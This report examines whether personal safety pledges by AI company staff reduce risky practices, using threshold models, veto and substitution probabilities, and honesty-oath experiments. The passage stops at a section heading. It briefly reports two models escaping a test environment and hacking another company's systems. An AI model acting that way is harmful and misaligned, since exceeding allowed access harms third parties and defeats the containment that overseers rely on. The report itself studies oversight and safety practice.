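# Whether personal safety pledges by employees reduce risky practices at AI developers

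## What an employee safety pledge is and what it would have to change

An employee safety pledge is a promise that an employee makes about their own conduct for the sake of safety, and that neither the employer nor the law imposes or enforces. Physicians, engineers and scientists have long written such oaths. The idea attracts interest among AI developers because many of the people who build the most capable systems also warn, publicly and under their own names, that these systems could slip out of human control. Any of those people could make a pledge without waiting for a government or a chief executive to act. Whether it would make AI development less risky depends on what the person promises and how much of the risk that person can affect.

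The promises come in four kinds, given here with invented samples of what an AI engineer might sign:

- A conduct pledge is a promise to follow safe practice in one's own daily work. Invented sample: "I will not switch off a monitoring check or skip a log review to keep a training run on schedule."
- A refusal pledge is a promise not to do a specified kind of work. Invented sample: "I will not work on training methods that make a model's reasoning harder for people to read."
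- A disclosure pledge is a promise to report or speak up about a hazard. Invented sample: "If I learn that a model reached customers before it had passed its required safety tests, I will tell the safety committee in writing within two days."
- A conditional pledge is a promise that binds only once a stated number of other people have made it. Invented sample: "Once 500 researchers at five named companies have signed this, I will stop work on making models more capable for three months."

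A conditional pledge differs from the others more in what triggers it than in what it promises. Signers usually promise to refuse something, as in a published draft pledge for researchers at frontier companies.

Real oaths tend to be much vaguer than these samples. *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) reproduces a scientists' oath from 1999 in which signers promise not to knowingly carry out research "to the detriment of humanity" and to oppose any harmful use of research already done. It also reproduces an updated Archimedean oath from 2000, whose signers promise to explain their choices to decision-makers and citizens, which comes close to a disclosure pledge. It is hard to tell when somebody has broken either oath. A researcher who thinks AI will help people on balance could sign the 1999 text and change nothing. This vagueness also makes the oaths' effects hard to study,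 because nobody can measure whether people keep a promise that doesn't name an act.

### What is not a pledge

A petition is a signed request that someone else act. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a petition in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. A signer who kept training models at full speed would not have broken any promise.

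A company commitment is a promise that executives make in the company's name. An early example is the set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the US government in 2023. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies meant these to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A more recent example is the accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord is not a personal promise by the engineers at those companies, whether or not they approve of it.

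A formal control is a rule, approval step, audit or law that carries authority or a penalty regardless of what staff have promised. Examples include codes of conduct and whistleblowing policies, which set out how staff may report wrongdoing. Outsiders often can't read these policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI's full whistleblowing policy was public, but only fragments of Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's were.

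Formal controls can also conflict with a pledge. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company had told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing its intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The two sides still dispute what happened. But anyone who makes a disclosure pledge at an AI company is also bound by confidentiality rules, and can be penalised for breaking those rules but not for breaking the pledge.

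Professional codes fall between a personal promise and a formal control. *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) proposes medicine as the model for AI, arguing that doctors can refuse unethical work without fear of repercussions because the public knows what they have undertaken to do. On this view, the protection comes from the profession's shared and well-known ethos, so a lone signer would not have it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) gives reason to doubt that AI developers could have the same protection soon. They come from many disciplines with different histories and incentives, and they have nothing like medicine's common professional culture, so an AI engineer who signs a pledge today does so as a private person.

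Press reports regularly blur these distinctions, partly because "pledge" is a short and flexible word. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* describes the company commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit as a "safe development pledge". TechRadar's *Tech giants sign pledge to develop AI "for the good of humanity"* calls one document, backed by more than 280 companies, a "pledge" in the headline and a "letter" just beneath it. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* likewise calls the September accord a pledge. The word also appears in the name of *The AI Pledge for Humanity*, a campaign to share the gains from AI through a basic income. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists a personal pledge by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, but it was to donate his equity.

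Readers have to check the text of a safety statement to find out whose conduct it covers, because executives sign staff petitions and also put their personal names to company accords. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and his company then endorsed it, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Headlines may not describe the text accurately. The headline of Gold (2026) is *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, but the statement itself requested tools that would make a slowdown possible.

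Employees' proposals for company commitments and outsiders' demands on staff can resemble employee pledges, but neither is one. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers commit to common limits on their models until they can monitor them better, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Those limits would apply to him only through OpenAI's commitment. The strategy of "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", which Mowshowitz (2026) defends in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, is a demand that outsiders make of staff. An employee who accepts it might then make a refusal pledge.

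### Who decides what at an AI developer

In this report, a risky practice is a decision or habit in building, testing or releasing AI that raises the chance of serious harm. Which of these practices a pledge could affect depends partly on how a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, turns an idea into a product. Companies differ in the details and change their procedures often, so this section gives only an outline.

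Executives decide how much computing power a new model will get, and research leaders settle its design. Engineers then run the training, which can take months, and save copies of the model as it improves. Other staff test what those copies can do, whether they could help somebody build a weapon or break into a network, and whether they behave as intended. Employees often use the model for their own work before any customer sees it. Senior managers consider the test results, the safeguards and the competition, and decide whether to release it.

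Published safety policies add some structure to the testing stage. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, counted twelve companies with such a policy. It found that the policies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (for example, in developing biological weapons or automating AI research) that call for a response from the company. The companies commit to running evaluations that would show whether a model is close to a threshold.

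An engineer who runs a training job can usually halt it, but keeping it halted takes authority, because a manager can tell a colleague to restart it. Some industries give workers stop-work authority, a recognised right to halt a task they judge unsafe, and the manager must then deal with the objection before work resumes. Without that right, the engineer can in effect only delay the job. Similarly, an evaluator can report a bad result or decline to approve a model, but the company's rules determine whether the release then waits. Executives can stop training, testing or release.

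Boards and governments could in principle stop them too. The September accord has each company designate an independent board committee to oversee its controls and see that problems get fixed. Government power is more contested. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. The bill would let the government halt a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and won it before a single court in Washington, and each order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin objected that this would mostly leave the company to decide for itself whether to stop.

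Individual employees control only some risky practices. One employee can disable a check that keeps raising alarms, skip a log review, give a test agent wider network access than it needs, or record an ambiguous result as a pass. But no single employee below the top sets the release date, the size of the safety team or the share of computing power that safety research receives. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests aims for organised staff, mostly matters that people organise over because they can't settle them alone: safety-team staffing, auditing requirements, openness about how the company allocates computing power, and access for independent evaluators.

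Much of the work falls in between. The same essay gives the hypothetical example of OpenAI's leadership ordering researchers to switch to a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and is harder to monitor. Researchers would have to carry out the order, and any of them could refuse. How much a refusal achieves depends on whether the employer can give the work to someone else.

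The four kinds of pledge should be judged separately. A conduct pledge acts directly on practices the signer controls, and the signer needs nobody's permission to keep it, but it does nothing about a rushed release date. Refusal, disclosure and conditional pledges can affect the release date, but only by putting pressure on the people who set it, and that pressure may fail.

### What would count as success

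A pledge could affect three separate outcomes: what signers do, what the company does, and how much harm follows. It could succeed on one and fail on another.

Suppose fifty engineers promise never to disable a monitoring check without a second person's approval. The pledge has changed their conduct if they disable fewer checks than they would have without it. Comparing them with colleagues who didn't sign wouldn't show this, because careful people are probably the most likely to sign. The pledge has changed the company's conduct if it leads managers to require everyone to get a second approval, or to move a deadline so that there is time for it. It has reduced harm if fewer dangerous incidents follow than would have otherwise.

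Each step can fail even if the one before it succeeds. Signers may keep their pledge while managers give the work it restricts to people who didn't sign. A company may slow down, but a rival may release something equally dangerous a month later. Conduct pledges have an advantage where the risky practice is an individual's own habit, because better habits can reduce harm without any change in company policy. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company's systems, as Gold reported. That account does not trace the escape to any one person's lapse, but a single lapse in containment work could matter a great deal.

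The ideal evidence would be a study of AI company staff who signed such a pledge. No such study appears to exist, and staff at AI companies do not appear to use any written conduct pledge that researchers could study. Colleagues may well have made private promises to one another, but outsiders would have no record of them to examine.

The search found no close match to an employee safety pledge. *A Hippocratic Oath for mathematicians?* (2021) notes that Oren Etzioni rewrote the Hippocratic Oath for AI practitioners in 2018, but there is no sign that the staff of an AI company adopted it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) cites a 2018 study by McNamara and colleagues as arguing that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had made no difference to how practitioners work. That is discouraging, but it is a second-hand summary,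 and it concerns a code that a society wrote for its field. Developers who have only seen a code haven't promised to follow it. Even people who want AI staff to act more boldly seem not to have proposed a conduct pledge. The Astral Codex Ten essay covers strikes, whistleblowing, quitting and deals between unions, but no promise about daily work.

A direct test would not be especially difficult. A developer could invite a randomly chosen half of its teams to sign a pledge, then compare how often each half skipped reviews or switched off checks, since its own systems probably record both. Until somebody does this, the case for or against pledges rests on indirect evidence, some kinds of which support stronger conclusions than others.

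Theory can explain how a promise could reduce harm, but only if its assumptions hold. Controlled experiments can show whether oaths and promises change signers' conduct, but they usually involve low stakes and people who don't build AI, and they provide almost no evidence about companies. Field studies in hazardous workplaces can measure harm itself, because factories and hospitals count injuries and infections. However, management usually introduces training, inspections or bonuses at the same time as a pledge, which makes the pledge's effect hard to isolate. Histories of scientists who refused work can cover the employer's or the government's decision, and sometimes whether the feared technology was built anyway, but there are few cases and no comparison group. The record of staff action at AI companies also covers company decisions, and in the right industry, but most of that action consisted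 of petitions, public letters and resignations rather than pledges. Surveys don't measure even signers' conduct, because they record only what researchers say they would do, for example if colleagues walked out.

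## How a personal promise could change a company's behaviour, in theory

Suppose an AI developer's managers want to release a model on Friday, before staff have finished testing whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon. One of the evaluators has publicly promised never to sign off an unfinished test. The promise could affect the release because the evaluator doesn't want to break it, because colleagues who know about it are readier to refuse as well, or because the managers expect resistance and decide to wait. It could also have affected, years earlier, who joined the testing team and who left. Each of these routes can fail, and most of the standard objections to pledges concern only one route.

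### Keeping one's word

An evaluator who has promised nothing may still refuse. They weigh their worry about the model against the risk of angering their manager, getting a poor performance review or losing their job. A promise gives them another reason to refuse, because breaking it would be uncomfortable and, if colleagues know about it, embarrassing.

A pledge changes the conduct only of people who were already fairly close to refusing. Suppose the evaluator gives their worry a weight of 6 and the personal consequences of refusing a weight of 8. They would sign off, but if a promise added 3 to the worry, they would refuse. The promise would make no difference to a colleague whose worry weighs 10, who would have refused anyway, or to one who could lose their visa along with their job and gives the consequences a weight of 20. The people whose conduct changes may be a small part of the signers,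 and probably don't include the most committed.

A promise also lets the signer decide in advance, at a calmer time, how to handle a whole class of cases, instead of working out the odds of disaster two days before a deadline. A vague oath doesn't help in this way, because the signer still has to argue the whole question close to the deadline, with a manager who may be persuasive. Experimenters have tried to measure how much an oath affects people's choices.

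Signing a pledge might instead make people more careless. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for cases where people behave well and then behave worse, as if they had earned some slack. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) pooled 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and found a licensing effect of 0.65 standard deviations among participants who were observed and 0.13 among those who were not. After they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones, the estimates were 0.51 and −0.01. They rated the evidence for licensing under observation, and the evidence against it in private, as moderate.

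Earlier reviews give less reason to worry. *Licensing via Credentials*, which replicates a 2001 experiment on the subject, reports that their pooled estimates ran from 0.18 to 0.32 before correction for publication bias. One correction method left an effect of 0.18, and another left −0.05, with a margin of error wide enough to include a small effect in either direction. Licensing may therefore be a problem for public promises, but this is far from established.

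If this effect is real, it is a problem for pledges, because most of the ways a pledge could influence other people require them to know about it. Specific wording offers some protection, since a signer can hardly use a promise never to disable a monitoring check to justify disabling one. Signers would more likely become lax about things the promise leaves out. For example, an engineer who is careful about the monitoring check might start skimming the logs. Conduct pledges are exposed to this because daily work consists of many small habits and no pledge can list them all. With refusal and disclosure pledges, the risk is that someone who has turned down one project or reported one hazard feels they have done their share.

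Conditional pledges look the most vulnerable. Signers get the credit at once and may never have to do anything for it.

### Showing colleagues that they are not alone

Several of the evaluator's colleagues may privately agree that the test should finish. They might all sign off anyway, because refusing alone is much more dangerous than refusing with others.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled choices of this sort. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of a group that the person would have to see act before joining in, which is the point where the perceived benefits of acting begin to exceed the perceived drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but he listed strikes as another application. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it, because being one of a few strikers is most dangerous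 for people with insecure jobs. By the same reasoning, a researcher on a work visa would have a higher threshold for refusing an order than one who is already rich.

In his best-known example, 100 people stand in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0, who will riot whatever anyone else does, breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the first person riots alone because nobody else is willing to be second.

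The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has acted by time t and F gives the share whose thresholds are at or below a given level. If 60% have acted, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will have acted by the next step. The process stops when a step adds nobody.

Granovetter thought models like this would be especially useful where most people clearly favour an action but nobody takes it. AI researchers who keep working on systems they describe as dangerous may be sincere but waiting for one another to act, although outsiders sometimes conclude that they don't mean what they say.

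A refusal pledge could matter a lot in such a group. Suppose that in the crowd that stalled at one person, any one of the other 99 promises to act regardless of what everybody else does, and keeps the promise. Two people now start, which is enough for those with a threshold of 2, and the cascade reaches all 100. This happens whether the person who promised was nearly ready to act or among the most reluctant. A single departure can also harm safety, because nobody acts if the one person willing to go first leaves the company.

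Granovetter's numbers can't bear much weight. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that his article contained no empirical test and that the people in his model are unrealistically exact, acting the moment the count reaches their threshold and otherwise waiting forever. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people were a little erratic and sometimes acted early, held back or dropped out again. In one version the average rate of such deviations was only about 3%. Most of the fragility disappeared, and a group with too few instigators could get going because somebody happened to act early. So the outcome of a refusal at an AI company probably wouldn't depend on a single person the way it does in Granovetter's example, though a large group of willing people can still fail to act.

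People also have to see each other act. Macy and Evtushenko note that a cascade can stall when the people who have joined have no ties to those who would join next. An AI company that divides confidential work among small teams creates this problem, because an evaluator could refuse and nobody outside the team would hear of it. A public pledge helps because it lets people on other teams know, before any crisis, who would refuse.

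That assumes they believe the promise. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, notes from an MIT course, that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. Because listeners ignore the messages, speakers have no reason to choose them carefully, which makes listeners right to ignore them. Messages can carry information if the speaker's and listener's interests are at least partly aligned, but not if the speaker wants the listener to do the same thing whatever the truth is.

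That last condition fits the evaluator and the managers fairly well. An evaluator who wants the test finished would like the managers to expect a refusal, whether or not the evaluator would actually refuse. If people could say "I will refuse" without risking anything, everyone who wanted the delay would say it, and the managers would learn who wants a delay but not who would refuse.

Colleagues have more in common with each other than with their employer. Two evaluators who would refuse to sign off together, but would hate to refuse alone, both gain from telling each other so honestly. An evaluator who intends to sign off might still bluff, because they might enjoy seeing others take a stand. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both the view that cheap talk generally leads people to good outcomes and the view that nobody should ever believe it. That seems right for pledges,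 since a promise that took no sacrifice to make could be of some use to colleagues but almost none as a warning to an employer.

Signing can be risky, however, and the risk makes a signature more informative. Suppose that 20% of staff really would refuse. If signing is anonymous and easy, perhaps 90% of them sign, but so do 30% of everyone else. Then 42% of staff have signed, and each signer has a 43% chance of being someone who would refuse. If signing is instead public and might hurt a person's career, perhaps only 60% of the real refusers sign, along with 5% of the others. Only 16% of staff have then signed, but each signer has a 75% chance of being someone who would refuse. Campaigners should therefore design a pledge differently depending on whether they want an impressive total or want to worry a chief executive.

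The cheap-talk objection is weak against a conduct pledge, which can work even if nobody else believes it. It applies to refusal and disclosure pledges to the extent that they are meant to influence others before the signer has to refuse or disclose anything. It is strongest against a conditional pledge whose trigger looks far off, because people who expect never to be called on can sign safely. As the number of signatures nears the trigger, signing gets riskier, so a late signature is stronger evidence that the signer is committed.

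### Making the risky choice more expensive

Managers also have to weigh the chance that an employee will refuse. Suppose releasing the model two weeks early is worth $10 million to the company, and a refusal that reached the press would cost it $40 million. The managers do better to wait if they think the chance of such a refusal is above one in four. A pledge can raise their estimate above that level, and so delay the release without anyone having to refuse, but only if the managers know about it.

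How much trouble a company expects from refusals depends on whether a refusal would stop the release. Suppose each of k people can block it, and each independently refuses with probability q. The release goes ahead only if none of them refuses, so the chance that somebody blocks it is 1 − (1 − q)^k. With ten people and a 10% chance of refusal each, that is about 65%, even though each person is unlikely to refuse.

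Suppose instead that the managers need only one person's signature and can ask m people in turn. They fail only if all m refuse, which has probability q^m. With three people who each have a 50% chance of refusing, that is 12.5%, even though each of them is five times as likely to refuse as each of the ten with vetoes.

| Chance that each person refuses | Chance of a block if any one of ten people can block | Chance of a block if managers can try three people |
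|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 89% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 73% |

A pledge that raised each person's chance of refusing from 10% to 20% would have a large effect on the people who signed it. Its effect on the company would depend on the company's rules. If any one of ten people can block the work, the pledge would raise the chance of a block by 24 percentage points, but if a manager can use any of the ten who agrees, it would raise it by less than one percentage point. Stop-work authority, or a rule that every evaluator must approve a release, puts a company in the middle column. Most ordinary work belongs in the right-hand column, because a manager can give it to someone else.

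Companies can also end up in the right-hand column while appearing to be in the middle one. Suppose a release needs ten approvals, each person has a 10% chance of refusing, and managers can replace any approver who objects with one of two other candidates. Refusals would then block the release about 1% of the time, compared with 65% if managers couldn't replace anyone. But managers have legitimate reasons not to give out vetoes, since ten people who each have a 10% chance of mistakenly objecting to a safe release would hold up 65% of safe releases.

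Both formulas assume that people decide independently, so one person's answer doesn't help predict another's. But colleagues read the same test results and talk to each other. Suppose half of managers' orders are ones nobody would refuse, and each person has a 20% chance of refusing any of the others. Each person still refuses 10% of orders on average, but ten people with vetoes now block 45% instead of 65%, because their refusals are concentrated on the same orders.

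When managers can look for substitutes, this clustering helps the people refusing. If each person has a 90% chance of refusing an order in the worse half and a 10% chance of refusing any other, each refuses 50% of orders on average. Three people would then all refuse the same order about 37% of the time, compared with 12.5% if each had a 50% chance of refusing every order. For the worse half, the figure is 73%. A shared pledge would tend to produce this clustering because it gets people to object to the same things. Refusing together therefore helps most when managers can find substitutes, since one person's refusal has the least effect then.

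If managers know who is likely to agree, they can choose those people as substitutes, which makes it less likely that everyone they ask will refuse. For example, if three candidates decide independently and their chances of refusing are 50%, 30% and 10%, all three will refuse only 1.5% of the time. Punishing the first person who refuses could make the other two even less likely to refuse, in which case their decisions would no longer be independent.

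### If someone else will do it anyway

The substitution formula takes each person's chance of refusing as given. But people who know that a substitute is available may be less willing to refuse at all. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this with a rather grim choice. They offered 124 participants, mainly students, €10 each to let a healthy mouse die. Another 128 got the same offer in groups of eight, on the condition that all eight of the group's mice would die if even one member took the money. A significantly larger share took it in the groups, although a person whose choice did turn out to be decisive would be killing eight mice rather than one. The less likely people thought it that their own refusal would make a difference, the more likely they were to take the money. Every group lost its mice. (The animals were surplus laboratory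 stock that would otherwise all have died, as participants learned afterwards, so the study saved some.)

The group's mice could survive only if all eight members refused, so the substitution formula applies with m = 8. Even if each member had a 50% chance of refusing, all eight would refuse only about 0.4% of the time.

In a second experiment, participants chose between €10 for themselves and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. When they decided one after another, almost nobody chose the charity after learning that someone earlier had taken the money. Similarly, once one employee complies with an order, colleagues who get the same order later might be more likely to comply, although AI staff have more at stake than €10 and have to keep working together.

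Senior executives reason this way too. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, who went to prison for his part in hiding the firm's losses. He said that if he had refused, the company would have found another finance chief, but that this didn't excuse him.

Fastow's second remark suggests one reply to the replacement objection. As Falk and colleagues observe, the excuse appeals to people who judge an act by its consequences, but not to those who think they should do right whether or not it changes the outcome. A promise may move somebody towards the second attitude, since breaking it is still breaking it even if a colleague would have done the same thing. Shared norms may also help. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports experimental results consistent with the possibility that a clear social norm limits the excuse's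 effect. The 2017 working-paper version made the stronger claim that people did not use the excuse at all where a norm marked the selfish act as immoral, but the later wording is probably the safer guide. If norms do limit the excuse, a pledge that became normal among AI engineers would do more to change behaviour than the same pledge signed by only a few.

These replies concern what signers do, but the employer can still look for someone else. Its chance of success depends on how many people can do the work. If only one researcher understands a training method well enough to run it, and that researcher has a 50% chance of refusing, there is a 50% chance that the work stops. A second qualified person with the same, independent chance of refusing cuts this to 25%, and a third to 12.5%. Scarce researchers therefore have leverage that most employees lack, though perhaps not for long, because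 a company that fears a refusal can train someone else.

Substitutes take time to find and brief, so even a refusal that doesn't stop the work can delay it. If three candidates each have an even chance of refusing, and each replacement takes two weeks to brief, the average delay is a week and a half. That could be enough time to finish the biological-weapons test, but it would hardly affect a research programme that runs for years.

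Automated research could remove most of this leverage. If the last candidate on the list is an AI system that will do the work whenever managers ask, there is no chance that everybody refuses, however determined the humans are. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. This suggests that one cooperative engineer can now cover for more absent ones than before, though it doesn't mean Claude could replace 80% of the engineers, since people still have to decide what to build and check the result. A model might decline some tasks itself, but the company trains it, and a promise by the staff doesn't bind it.

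Automation could weaken vetoes in the same way. If a company needs two human approvals where it used to need ten, and each approver has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of a block falls from 65% to 19%.

A rival company can also substitute for employees who refuse to do risky work. Axios describes the companies as in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if they all slowed down but any company that slows alone risks losing to the others. This is the main argument for conditional pledges that cover several companies, since employees at rival companies would be asked to sign too.

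The replacement objection is much weaker against a conduct pledge. If a pledge stops an engineer from switching off a monitoring check out of impatience, nobody will step in to switch it off instead, because no manager wanted it off. If a manager did want it off, the engineer would be refusing an order, and the objection would apply again.

The odds favour employees who pledge to disclose. An employer who wants to hide a failed test needs everyone who knows about it to keep quiet, so the formula for vetoes applies. If ten people each have a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 65%. Replacing one of them doesn't erase what that person knows. But each may wait for somebody else to speak. If knowing that nine others could report it cuts each person's chance to 3%, the chance of any report falls to 26%. A promise to report personally, within a fixed time, is a sensible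 remedy. Even then, a report changes the company's behaviour only if whoever receives it has the power and the wish to act on it.

### Leaving or staying

An evaluator whose objections are overruled has to decide whether to quit. Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic treatment of this choice. Exit means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and voice means staying and trying to improve it. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving and complain first. Hirschman thought that exit and voice could either help or undermine each other. Managers take a complaint more seriously from someone who could leave, but if leaving is easy, people may never learn to complain effectively.

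Hirschman also worried about who leaves. When a state school gets worse, the parents who care most about education may be the first to move their children to private schools, and they would have fought hardest to improve the school. The same could happen to a testing team. Suppose ten evaluators can each block a release. Two of them each have a 50% chance of refusing a bad one, and the other eight each have a 5% chance. Somebody blocks it about 83% of the time. If the two careful evaluators resign and the company hires two more like the other eight, the figure drops to 40%, but an outsider who counted the evaluators would see no change.

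This objection applies most to refusal pledges, especially those that oblige signers to quit or give managers an excuse to push them out. A promise to refuse a task while staying in the job avoids some of the damage, if the company tolerates it. Disclosure pledges depend even more on people staying, because someone who has left can report only the hazards they saw before leaving. Conduct pledges give people little reason to leave, although a manager in a hurry may move slow, careful engineers off urgent projects, which has a similar effect. A conditional pledge to stop work for a few months lets people keep their jobs unless the company fires them for it.

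Staying also has risks. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but kept their posts, and described how a government can tame such people by treating dissent as their expected role. Their colleagues know what they will say, hear them out, and continue the policy. An AI company could treat its safety staff the same way. A pledge with a definite limit makes this harder, because the signer has said in advance when talking will no longer be enough.

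Leaving does not always harm safety. The resignation of a researcher who is hard to replace can slow the company down and may alarm the public or a regulator. If the researcher moves to a more cautious developer, that developer gains talent and the careless one loses it, but the careless one also loses an internal critic. Whether the benefit outweighs that loss depends on whether the critic could block anything, since little is lost if managers could always bypass them.

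Pledges can also affect hiring. If many people on a team have signed, careful applicants have a reason to prefer that team, and each one who joins makes the next person who refuses less isolated. This would reverse Hirschman's process, but only if the employer is willing to hire such applicants. An employer could just as easily use a public list of signers to avoid hiring them.

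## Experiments on oaths, promises and codes of conduct

Psychologists and economists have run many experiments on whether promises change people's conduct. Nearly all of them test honesty, because researchers can set up a game in which people gain by lying and then count the lies. The results apply most directly to promises about truthful reporting, such as an evaluator's promise not to record an ambiguous result as a pass. They apply less to a promise to review every log, which people can break through tiredness as well as dishonesty, and less still to a promise to refuse work.

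### A test of 21 oaths

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment. It was published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in January 2025 as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. Forty-four researchers proposed 98 ways of using an oath to make people more honest. They narrowed these to 20 oaths, added a plain one for comparison, and tested them on 21,506 people in the UK and the US. They randomly assigned each person to see one of the oaths or none, with about 950 people seeing none.

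Participants sorted numbers into odd and even against the clock and earned a penny for every second they had left, or 49p on average. They then reported their income, and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross as a tax, so they could keep more of their earnings by underreporting. People in the oath groups could commit themselves by ticking a box or retyping the text. Both were optional, but only about 2% did neither.

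People who saw no oath declared 82.3% of their income on average, compared with 86.2% across all the oaths. That is a difference of 0.09 standard deviations, which is small. But the oaths varied a good deal, as a selection of them shows:

| What people promised | Average share of income declared | People who under-reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
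| The same, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The same, to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| The same, as "an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% |
| The same, with a statement that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| To give honest information when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

The most effective oath named the act that people were about to perform. Appeals to honour, trust and good character, which fill most professional oaths, did little or nothing. Ten of the 21 oaths had statistically significant effects after adjustment for multiple comparisons, ranging from 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The top figure is probably a little high, because the largest of many estimates tends to be inflated by chance. A correction for this reduced it to 7.4 points.

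Most of the cheating continued even with the most effective oath. If 31 in 100 people under-reported without an oath, about 19 in 100 still did so with it.

The case for specific wording is also weaker than it looks in the table. The oaths clearly differed as a set, but no single wording beat the plain oath after correction for multiple comparisons. A promise that mentions a rule also tells people what the rule is, and the study had no group that read the same information without making a promise. Part of the benefit may therefore come from clearer instructions, which an AI developer could provide without a pledge by writing clearer test procedures.

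On average, retyping an oath worked about as well as ticking a box. For the most effective oath, though, retyping raised compliance by 12.6 points, compared with 5.0 for ticking a box.

The researchers' own predictions of which oaths would work best were almost uncorrelated with the results (a correlation of 0.07). Other behavioural scientists, finance professionals and members of the public predicted only slightly better. People who draft a pledge for AI staff will probably be no better at guessing which version works, so they would do well to try several.

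Other estimates are similar once researchers allow for publication bias. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 124 effects that found an average of 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after correction. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, a separate series of experiments, found an effect of 0.13, although in one of its studies the oath made people more dishonest, perhaps because they resented it. Honesty oaths therefore probably reduce dishonesty slightly on average.

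### Lies that people don't call lies

*Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) used a more solemn procedure. Before entering the laboratory, each participant met a member of the research team alone and read a form headed "solemn oath", which contained a promise to tell the truth throughout the experiment. Participants could decline and knew nothing yet about the task. Of 230 people, 222 signed.

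The signers then played a game in which they saw the roll of a die and sent a message about it to another player, who guessed the number. Both players' earnings depended on whether the guess was right, and the second player could not check the message. In some rounds the sender gained from a successful lie at the other player's expense, and in others both players gained.

The oath's effect depended on the wording of the instructions. With neutral wording about choosing a message, the oath reduced lying significantly only in a version where each person made a single decision. When the instructions used the word "lie" for a false message, people under oath lied half as often as people who were not offered the oath. Signers also took longer to decide.

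People who have promised to be honest may fail to notice that a choice falls under the promise. This seems a serious problem for AI work, where a false result seldom looks like a lie to the person recording it. An evaluator might see it as a judgement call on a noisy test, or think the next version will fix the failure anyway. A pledge could address this by listing such cases in advance, for example by stating that a test that crashed halfway does not count as passed.

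A related experiment, *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, found that offering future managers a truth-telling oath lowered the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%. The evidence for that overall drop is weak, since it misses the usual threshold for statistical significance even on a lenient, one-sided test. But the oath reduced selfish lies by more than half, and had much less effect on lies that benefited both players.

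That second finding suggests a weakness in safety pledges. Recording a doubtful test as a pass can look like a favour to everyone present, because the team keeps its deadline, the manager is pleased, and the people it might harm are elsewhere. If oaths mainly deter people from knowingly cheating someone, they will do less to prevent a lie that the whole team would welcome.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether oaths influence the worst offenders. In *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (2020), Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues used tax games similar to the one above and found that an oath affected only people who lied in part and did not change the number of chronic liars. In the larger study, the share of people who hid their entire income was slightly lower with an oath, at about 7% on the study's totals, compared with 9.4% without one. Still, most people intent on cheating as much as they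 could seem to have signed the oath and cheated anyway.

### Two famous findings that failed

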